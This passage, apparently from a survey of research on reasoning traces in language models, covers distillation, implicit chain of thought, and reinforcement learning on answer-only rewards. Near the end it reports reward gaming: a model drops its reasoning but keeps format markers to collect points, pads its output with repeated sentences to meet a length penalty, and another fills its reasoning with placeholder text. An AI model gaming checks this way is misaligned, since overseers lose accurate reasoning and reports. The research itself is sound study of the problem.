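|---|---|---|
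| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The larger Qwen students showed the same pattern in a milder form. The error rate on ARC-Challenge did not clearly change. It fell slightly when measured over all steps but rose by 1.1 points when averaged by question, which gives short traces as much weight as long ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that ARC-Challenge explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, which leaves less room for unsupported claims. On GSM8K the student's steps got worse, but the teacher's error rate, 8.8%, was higher than the original student's, so the student may have learned some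 of its errors from the teacher.

Mistral-7B started with the worst answers and the worst steps, and both improved after distillation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the traces gave this weaker model medical competence it had lacked. The improvement in its steps is uncertain because the judge gave no verdict on 14.9% of the distilled model's steps, compared with 0.1% of the original's. If all the undecided steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after distillation.

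The distilled student seems to be less settled on an answer before it starts reasoning than the original model is. This is evidence against the idea that the main result arises because the student chooses an option first and then writes a justification for it. Jiang and colleagues cut each trace short at successive steps, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of the option it eventually chose. Before the first step, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. The lowest probability along the way was 0.69 in the original model and 0.49 in the distilled one, which also settled on its answer slightly later.

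Distillation thus made the student less committed to its answers in advance, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. But it does not show that the written steps produced the answers, because both models still leaned strongly towards their final answers before writing anything, compared with a chance level of 0.25 on four options. The audit tested whether the steps were true, not whether they reflected how the model reached its answers.

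### Students trained on wrong traces

If traces help a student by teaching it how to reason, training it on wrong traces should make it perform worse. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, using questions about supplied passages. One question in their CoTemp dataset asks who else employed a man while he worked at a university. A correct trace names the type of question (one event happening during another) and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for a museum from 1964 to 1975. To make the wrong traces, they used a program that substituted a wrong question type and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer, the museum.

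They fine-tuned student models on questions with no reasoning traces, correct traces or wrong traces. The table shows the students' answer accuracy on new questions from CoTemp, MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple stories).

| Student and dataset | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
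| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a trace's correctness is not reliably related to the answer's correctness. The table supports this conclusion but not the stronger claim that wrong traces are as good as correct ones. Students did better with wrong traces than with correct ones in three of the seven rows and worse in four, including the only row with a larger student. In three rows, students did best without any traces.

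Students trained on wrong traces did not always write wrong traces. On MARCO, they quoted the relevant text more often than students trained on correct traces did (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B). The bAbI results are easier to interpret because the Qwen student trained on wrong traces never quoted the right facts, yet it answered 95.2% of questions correctly. Its answers can't have depended on the facts in its traces, so it must have taken them from the passage in some other way. This was clearly possible, since the student trained without traces did even better.

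Traces that helped accuracy were not the ones people found easiest to follow. Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned student models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, which gave most of them their highest accuracy on CoTemp. A hundred people each rated one kind of trace. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand the conclusion, and the short correct traces scored 4.86.

### Scrambled traces and the order of the answer

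A trace might help a student by improving its weights during training or by giving it something to work from when it answers. To separate these effects, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained some students to write the trace before the answer and others to write it afterwards. A trace written afterwards can't influence the answer at test time.

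The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote short explanations for three sets of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of the student, GPT-2, on one of these sets, CommonsenseQA.

| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Trace, then answer | 67.2% |
| Answer, then trace | 70.9% |
| Scrambled trace, then answer | 34.6% |
| Answer, then scrambled trace | 69.6% |

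Traces placed after the answer helped more than traces placed before it, for all three student models and all three datasets. Scrambling the words of a trace made little difference when it came after the answer but greatly reduced performance when it came first, probably because the student then had to write a long jumble and base its answer on it.

The words themselves still mattered. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated which 15 tokens of each trace most influenced the answer. Training on the answer followed by only these tokens gave 71.3% accuracy. Replacing them with 15 words similar in meaning to the answer gave 63.8%, about the same as using no trace. One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, and the useful words include "strength", "translate" and "throw". These connect the question to the answer, whereas synonyms for "bodybuilder" would not.

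Training a model on text that follows an answer can improve the answer because the same weights produce both. To predict "strength" after a question about pitching, the network has to represent the question in a way that makes that word likely, and it can use the same representation when it produces the answer. This account is plausible, but Wadhwa and colleagues say they have not fully established the mechanism.

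On such questions, a trace can work mainly as a richer label. The student can benefit from seeing which ideas are relevant without learning to combine them in an argument, so a high score after trace distillation is poor evidence that the student learned to reason as the teacher did. The finding may not extend to problems that need several dependent calculations, where the order of the steps carries much of the information.

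A model can also learn something from traces that accuracy on the training task doesn't measure. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from supplied texts, and tested it on MuSiQue and a similar benchmark, 2Wiki. Training on answers alone raised its score on MuSiQue from 34.2% to 56.2% but lowered its score on 2Wiki from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on the model's own traces that ended in right answers raised its MuSiQue score less, to 42.6%, but also slightly raised its 2Wiki score, to 52.1%.

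Li and colleagues did better on both benchmarks (58.4% and 68.6%) by having another model revise the student's traces against the supplied texts. They then selected the candidate trace that made the right answer most probable for the original student. They caution that a trace can pass this test even if some of its steps are wrong.

### Training a model to leave out the steps

Models take time to write out their reasoning steps. In one experiment, models wrote 246 tokens before the answer when they multiplied two nine-digit numbers by the usual school method. Researchers have therefore tried to move the calculation into the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on as they process each token. They call this implicit chain of thought.

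In the first version, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a teacher network learns to write out the steps, and a second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. A student network then uses these predicted states in place of written steps. GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, solved 97% of four-digit multiplications with this method but only 10% of five-digit ones.

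Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They first trained a model to write all the steps, then removed the steps a few tokens at a time and continued training. Take 12 × 34, with the digits of every number in reverse order, as in their data. The steps are 48 and 360, and the answer is 408. The model's target changes as follows:

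1. 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4
2. 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4
3. + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4

This continues until only 8 0 4 is left. If s of the m step tokens are gone, the loss is

−log p(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

The model still has to predict the remaining steps, which depend on the missing ones, so it does better if it computes the missing ones internally. Each removal requires only a little more hidden computation than the model already performs. An ordinary model trained on answers has to learn the entire calculation at once.

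Whether training succeeds depends partly on the removal schedule. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data, and removing 16 made training fail. Removing steps from the end instead of the beginning also worked much worse. The researchers suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, while the last steps have to fit into the few positions just before the answer. The random seed also mattered. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their seed, and one succeeded while the other failed.

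| Task and model | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

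On nine-digit multiplication, the model was 11 times faster than one that wrote out its steps. On word problems, removing the steps lowered accuracy a lot, and Phi-3 kept almost none of the benefit of writing them out. This may be partly because every multiplication follows the same procedure, while each word problem needs its own sequence of steps.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the reasoning steps all at once. They had a model answer questions by slow methods, such as rephrasing the question first or writing a chain of thought, and kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on. They then fine-tuned the same model to give those answers directly. This worked for several of the methods but not for chain of thought on mathematics problems, which is consistent with the losses on GSM8K above.

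### What the network computes in place of the steps

A model that multiplies correctly without writing out the steps might have learned to do the calculation internally or to reach the answer some other way. To find out which, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication while gradually removing the written steps. They then examined its internal workings and compared it with an identical network trained only on answers.

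Number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. The digit of the product in position k comes from three formulas:

sₖ = sum of all aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + (carry from position k − 1)

digit = tₖ mod 10, carry = tₖ divided by 10, rounded down

For 12 × 34, s₀ is 2·4 = 8, so the last digit is 8 with no carry. s₁ is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. s₂ is 1·3 = 3, and adding the carry gives 4. The product is 408. A middle digit of a longer product depends on many pairs of digits. In four-digit multiplication, for example, the digit in position 3 depends on ten pairs. The running total tₖ is enough to determine the current digit and the next carry.

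The network trained with steps solved all of the test problems, and the network trained only on answers solved less than 1%. The second network still got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the last two digits and the first, later learned the third from the right, and never learned the four in between. A larger network with 12 layers did no better.

Bai and colleagues first changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the product. The effects matched the formulas in the successful network, but in the failed one, some input digits that should have affected the product's middle digits did not. They then trained probes to read the running total tₖ from the hidden states, and the probes were much more accurate on the successful network.

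The attention heads suggest how the network builds this total. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit of a and one digit of b, and stores information about the pair at the current position in the text. The second layer then collects the stored pairs needed for the next digit of the product. For the digit in position 2, for example, it reads from the positions that hold a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with earlier pairs that determine the carry.

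The hidden calculation appears to differ from the one the network had learned to write. In the written steps, the network multiplied all of a by one digit of b at a time and added the results, as in school long multiplication. Internally, it groups pairs of digits by the digit of the product they contribute to. Both methods are valid. Gradually removing the steps seems to have led the network to a different, efficient calculation, so even a sound written trace from early in training would not describe how the finished network works.

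A probe shows that a quantity is present but doesn't prove that later layers use it, and Bai and colleagues describe their account of the network as partial. They tested their explanation of why the other network failed by training a new two-layer network on answers, with an additional loss for predicting tₖ from its hidden states. It reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. The training data had contained enough information to learn multiplication, but training on answers alone had not led the other network to learn the intermediate quantity it needed.

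Researchers disagree about the source of the difficulty. Bai and colleagues attribute it to transformers' trouble learning connections between distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that those distances arise only because the numbers are written in a line. If the products of digit pairs are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Training can also succeed without supervised steps. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained GPT-2 Small on a mixture of shorter and longer multiplications and reached 14 digits. Similarly, Ran-Milo and colleagues' models learned a procedure from answers alone when the training data included enough easy problems.

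### When missing steps mean missing reasons

The multiplication network shows that a model can have reasons for its answers without writing them down. It computes its answers from the right digits, using the right intermediate quantities, but a reader can't tell from the output whether the model did this, guessed, or followed a shortcut.

How much accuracy shows about the way a model reaches its answers depends on the task. Deng and colleagues trained on 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. A model that gets every digit right on 99% of new pairs can't have memorised or guessed the answers, so it must have learned a widely applicable procedure. On a four-option medical exam, a model can gain almost ten points by slightly favouring answers it was already giving. GSM8K lies between these cases. Its numerical answers are hard to guess, but similar problems recur and the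 wording may hint at the operations, so a score of 51% without written steps doesn't show whether the model computes the intermediate quantities. Deng and colleagues left the study of the model's hidden states to later work.

There is also a limit to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the ones before it. When a problem needs more dependent steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write some of them down or lose accuracy. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small solved over 70% of the problems when it wrote out some of the steps, at four times the speed of writing out all of them, but it failed when it wrote out none. The chain-following task of Ran-Milo and colleagues probably has the same limit. If a model correctly answers a long enough problem of this kind without writing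 anything down, it has not performed all the steps, and the answer must come from memory, luck or a shortcut.

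## Reinforcement learning on final answers

In trace distillation, a model learns to imitate another model's reasoning, while in reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, it learns from its own traces. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation, but sound derivations may receive more reward over many questions because they reach the right answer more often. Whether this training teaches sound reasoning therefore depends largely on how often unsound traces also end in the right answer.

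### One score for every token

Let π(y | q) be the probability that a model writes response y to question q, and let R(y) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

J = Σ π(y | q) · R(y), summed over all possible responses y

A policy gradient method changes the weights in the direction in which J rises fastest, written ∇J. Because ∇π = π · ∇log π,

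∇J = average of R(y) · ∇log π(y | q) over responses sampled from the model

The model writes a response one token at a time, so its log-probability is a sum over the tokens:

log π(y | q) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The reward is a single number that multiplies this whole sum, so it scales every term by the same amount, including those for the first word of the trace, a wrong step in the middle and the answer.

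Every token in a rewarded trace gets the same multiplier, but training strengthens the least expected tokens most. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is the multiplier times 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01 times the multiplier, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8 times. The least expected tokens can include a sudden jump to the right result.

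Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1, has the model answer each question several times and replaces the reward with an advantage:

A = (R − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group of responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* notes that every token in a response gets the same advantage.

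Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and is right 4 times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If one of the right responses contains two mistakes that cancel out, the tokens of both mistakes get +1.73. If one of the wrong responses is a good derivation with an arithmetic slip in the last line, all its correct steps get −0.58.

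The advantage also depends on how rare success is. If only one of the 16 responses is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a lucky guess on a hard question is reinforced more strongly than a careful derivation on an easier one. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero, and the question no longer affects the traces even if half of them are unsound.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward at each point in the response, so the multiplier can vary from token to token. But when the reward depends only on the answer, the second network learns to predict whether the answer will be right, so a wrong step that usually leads to a right answer still gets a high prediction.

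### Why sound traces can gain on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that GRPO favours sound traces even though it never checks them. Let p be the share of a model's traces that are sound. Let α be the probability of a right answer after a sound trace, and β the probability of a right answer after an unsound one. The mean reward is then

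μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound trace earns α on average, which differs from the mean by (1 − p)(α − β). An unsound trace earns β, which differs from it by −p(α − β). Dividing by σ gives the theorem:

average advantage of a sound trace = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

average advantage of an unsound trace = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training should make sound traces more common. The theorem also requires groups large enough for stable averages and some variation in reward within each group.

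The condition α > β is easy to meet because Wen and colleagues count a trace as correct only if it is accurate and complete. Such a trace should nearly always end in the right answer, unless the model miscopies its result or the reference answer is wrong. The size of the gap between α and β matters more. In the table, 20% of traces are sound, 90% of those end in the right answer, and only β varies. Because the reward is 0 or 1, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)).

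| Situation | β | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hard to guess | 0.05 | +1.64 | −0.41 |
| Two options, one picked at random | 0.50 | +0.65 | −0.16 |
| Answer usually recalled | 0.85 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Recall more reliable than derivation | 0.95 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

In the third row the theorem still holds, but the difference between sound and unsound traces is only 0.14, compared with 2.05 in the first row. Individual responses vary around the average by much more than 0.14, so training would need hundreds of times as many samples to detect the difference as reliably as in the first row. In the fourth row the condition fails and training favours unsound traces.

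The theorem also treats all unsound traces as one group, although some kinds can be right far more often than others. Suppose 20% of traces are sound and right 90% of the time, 10% recall the answer and are right 95% of the time, and the other 70% are confused and right 5% of the time. Unsound traces are then right only 16% of the time, so the condition holds, and their average advantage is −0.32. But the traces that recall the answer average +1.38, slightly more than the +1.28 for sound ones. Training on this question therefore makes confused traces less likely, and both recall and sound reasoning more likely.

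Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases from pretraining can lead to right answers by coincidence, and that training may then reinforce those biases. They also say that the theorem covers the training questions and does not guarantee that the improvement carries over to new ones.

### Counting only right answers with sound traces

The theorem was part of a dispute about whether this training teaches models anything new. Researchers often measure Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses is right. Yue and colleagues had found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat the original models when K was small, but the original models overtook them as K grew. They inferred that the original model already contained all the correct reasoning paths, and that training only made it find them sooner.

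Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes at large K are right answers with bad reasoning. This can happen by chance. Answers on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K responses has both a right answer and a sound trace. If D of G sampled responses meet both conditions, the estimate is

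CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. If 4 of 16 responses are right, Pass@4 is 73%. If only one of those four has a sound trace, CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each trace several times. On Pass@K, the base model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the reinforcement-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the training data for Qwen2.5-32B was collected.

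The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, which the untrained model could solve within a few attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and more free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematical with whole-number answers. The results also depend on the judge. At large K, one flawed trace that the judge wrongly accepts is enough to count as success, although the trained model also scored well under the strictest rule, which required every judgement of a trace to be positive.

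Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves to see when the traces improved. Among right answers to the training questions, the share with sound traces started rising almost immediately and kept rising. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of those right answers still had flawed traces. Further training on answers has little effect on these questions, because the advantages shrink to zero when nearly every response is right.

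### Six ways to be right by mistake

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* examined such flawed traces. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems with a reward for the final answer. They then sampled four responses to each of 170 questions from four benchmarks. Four annotators trained in advanced mathematics checked the solutions and sorted the false positives into six types.

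| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0, when x is in fact 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
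| Irrelevant errors | Getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Forgetting to rule out x = 0 leaves a small gap in an argument, while crossing out the sixes is not a valid argument at all. The count of false positives therefore depends on how strictly the annotators treat gaps.

One problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid the three operations one at a time but counted each as a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because every two rounds return the point to where it was, but its solution didn't use this fact.

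Miracle steps are the type of false positive most relevant to whether the answer came from the trace at all. To investigate them, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and used beam search to find its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

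The researchers think the model had probably memorised many of these answers in pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed. They describe the link as a correlation, and 64 attempts give the model many chances to hit an answer it hasn't memorised. For an AIME problem with the answer 809, its answers also included 807, 808 and 810, as well as 1012, 1350 and 1518, which are too large to be AIME answers. The model seems to have been at least partly estimating. Either way, the model could often get close to the answer without a derivation, which raises β and weakens the advantage of sound traces.

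The study also tested four leading models of 2025, all since superseded, on 32 questions chosen because every right answer from the researchers' small model was a false positive. Annotators found unsound solutions behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The o4-mini solutions were often too brief to check fully. The problem was therefore not confined to small models, but these figures cannot be used to estimate how common it is on ordinary questions or in current models.

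### A reward based on a marking scheme

To reward the reasoning as well as the answer, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem. The schemes gave points for things like checking conditions and linking each step to the next, whichever method a solution used. The researchers trained a second 4-billion-parameter model to apply the schemes, and replaced the final-answer reward with its score, rescaled from 0 to 1. The rest of the training stayed the same.

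On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 responses had a right answer and a solution that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The chance that at least one had a right answer, regardless of its solution, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the new reward also helped the model find more right answers. The number of miracle steps Gemini found fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for small slips. In the reflection problem, for example, the retrained model proved that two rounds cancel out and used this to get the answer, then made a mistake in an unnecessary check at the end.

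The annotators' own labels show a more modest improvement. They marked 152 of the 403 right answers (38%) from the model trained on answers as false positives, compared with 153 of 457 (33%) from the model trained on marking schemes. The number of right answers with sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. The label "false positive" covers any flaw in the solution, whether a small slip or a miracle step.

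Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, scored the examples used to train the reward model, and judged the final solutions, so its judgements could have been biased towards models trained using its scores. The annotators found no sign of this bias. Gemini accepted only 9 of the 304 false positives they identified, and 8 of those 9 came from the model trained on answers. However, the study can't separate the benefit of marking schemes from that of help from a much stronger model. Also, 17.6% of the solutions to which the reward model gave full marks were false positives.

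### How far the size of the answer space explains the problem

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge found flawed reasoning behind many correct choices between two responses but almost never behind correct answers on MATH-500, which seems to contradict these results. The paper attributes the difference to the number of possible answers. Developers who train models on mathematics often avoid small answer spaces by removing multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open-ended questions, but they cannot do this for a task that is inherently a choice between two options.

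The annotators' labels in the marking-scheme study fit this explanation only in part. Combining both of its models, these are the shares of right answers that were false positives:

| Benchmark | Right answers examined | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

MATH-500 has the lowest rate, which narrows the disagreement. The rest may come from differences between the models and from annotators who counted missing checks as flaws. But OlympiadBench has the highest rate, even though its answers include formulas, intervals and functions and are very hard to guess.

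Difficulty probably accounts for much of this. Among right answers, the share with unsound traces is (1 − p)β/μ. Suppose unsound traces reach the right answer 5% of the time (β) and sound traces 90% of the time (α). If 80% of a model's traces are sound, only 1.4% of its right answers are false positives. If 2% of its traces are sound, 73% of its right answers are false positives. A large answer space keeps β low, but on problems that the model can rarely solve properly, even a low β produces mostly false positives. A large answer space also doesn't prevent false positives when the model remembers the answer, or when a proof has a gap that happens not to matter.

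For choices between two responses, the paper adds a bonus for the critique to the reward. A right choice earns 1, plus λ if the main points of the model's critique sufficiently match those of a human critique. A wrong choice earns nothing, however good the critique, because the researchers found that wrong choices almost always came with bad critiques. Two models trained this way chose the better response more often than the same models trained on the choice alone. In terms of the theorem, the two-way choice had narrowed the gap between the average rewards of good and bad critiques, and the bonus widens it.

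### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A reasoning trace can be sound and still have no effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* used two measures to study how training changes the role of the trace, neither of which tests whether its steps are true.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how much the model's confidence in its answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it gave after the full trace. Then

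CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases as they differ more. If the model assigns its answer a probability of 90% before the first word of the trace and that probability never changes, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% until the last step and then rises to 90%, nearly every term is 0.53 with base-2 logarithms.

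The second, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the answer from the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then works out the answer from what is left, once with the question and once without it. A trace scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with some steps missing.

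The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, one at a time, using GRPO with a reward based on the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short made almost no difference to the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy went with gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57) but not clearly with gains in CIR (0.17).

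A likely reason is that the model could learn many of these tasks without reasoning in words. The researchers trained it again with instructions to give only the answer. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that wrote traces was about 5 points less accurate on average than the version that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. So training tended to produce or preserve traces that mattered when writing them helped the model get the answer. When traces didn't help, the reward did nothing to keep them informative. In one extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B learned to fill its reasoning section on a number puzzle with "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

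Training gave better results on harder mathematics. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, it raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the results of Ran-Milo and colleagues, whose chain-following task cannot be solved at every length without intermediate steps. When a task requires written steps, rewarding correct answers also reinforces writing those steps.

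For the remaining tasks, the researchers added one of the measures to the reward:

reward = (score for the answer) + α · SR, or (score for the answer) + β · CIR

Here α and β are weights, and 1 worked best for both. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The additional reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, because that reward contains no information about how to solve them.

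A high CIR still doesn't prove that the reasoning is good. It rewards a model for staying unsure until late in the trace, and a trace built on a false step can change the answer as much as one built on a true step. The joint reward makes the trace more relevant to the answer, but a developer who needs true steps has to check them separately, which is the aim of process supervision.

### A model that stopped giving reasons

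The joint reward prevents a failure that occurred in another experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to read descriptions of two research ideas and predict which had scored better on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a right prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It could also gain or lose half a point depending on whether it marked off a space for its reasoning, and another half point depending on whether it labelled its answer.

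Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still marked off a space for it, so it earned points for format as well as for right answers. Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model responded by repeating three or four sentences before its prediction. Each change had added a requirement that a program could check, and the model met it without giving reasons.

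Fine-tuning the model on written explanations before reinforcement learning worked better. The model then kept writing coherent reasons when trained with the DAPO algorithm, but with another algorithm, Dr. GRPO, its reasons shrank during training to superficial ones, such as the claim that an idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date. Both versions scored 71.35% accuracy on the main test, so this score did not reflect the difference in their reasons.

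A version fine-tuned to give only its prediction did even better on that test, at 77.10%. On an independently built set of comparisons, the version with superficial reasons scored highest, at 67.49%, followed by the prediction-only version at 63.43% and the version with coherent reasons at 61.83%. Reinforcement learning may have helped the model generalise, but better explanations do not account for the gain. The task has only two possible answers, and it may not be possible to derive the right one from the descriptions, so rewarding the prediction gives sound reasons little advantage.

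### What the model brings to training

The theorem suggests that results should depend on how the model reasons before reinforcement learning begins, since that reasoning sets the starting values of p, α and β. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found large differences of this kind between Qwen and Llama models trained on very little data. Trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama 3.2-3B came within 1% of its maximum training reward after 55 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model with much more mathematics in its pretraining, took 302 steps to get that close to its own maximum, and its accuracy rose by 29.7 points.

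A language model judged whether each trace contained the information needed to justify its answer and was consistent with it. Rahman and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it is closer to soundness as defined here, since it does not test what led the model to the answer. On the mathematics problems, the traces for Llama's correct answers met both criteria much less often than those for Qwen's. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorising answers. Their conclusion is supported by a test in which they replaced up to 90% of the reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Llama's training reward rose along nearly the same curve whatever the share of false answers.

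The two families differ in many ways, so Rahman and colleagues also changed Llama itself. They fine-tuned two copies of the untuned Llama 3.2-3B on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, one with full reasoning traces and one with only final solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning under three difficult conditions: eight training problems, 70% false reference answers, and a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own responses. The copy fine-tuned on traces improved modestly on new problems under the first and third conditions, while the other copy did not improve under any. When the researchers first trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, fine-tuning on traces led to larger gains under all three conditions. Without traces, the additional text helped only modestly, and only with false reference answers.

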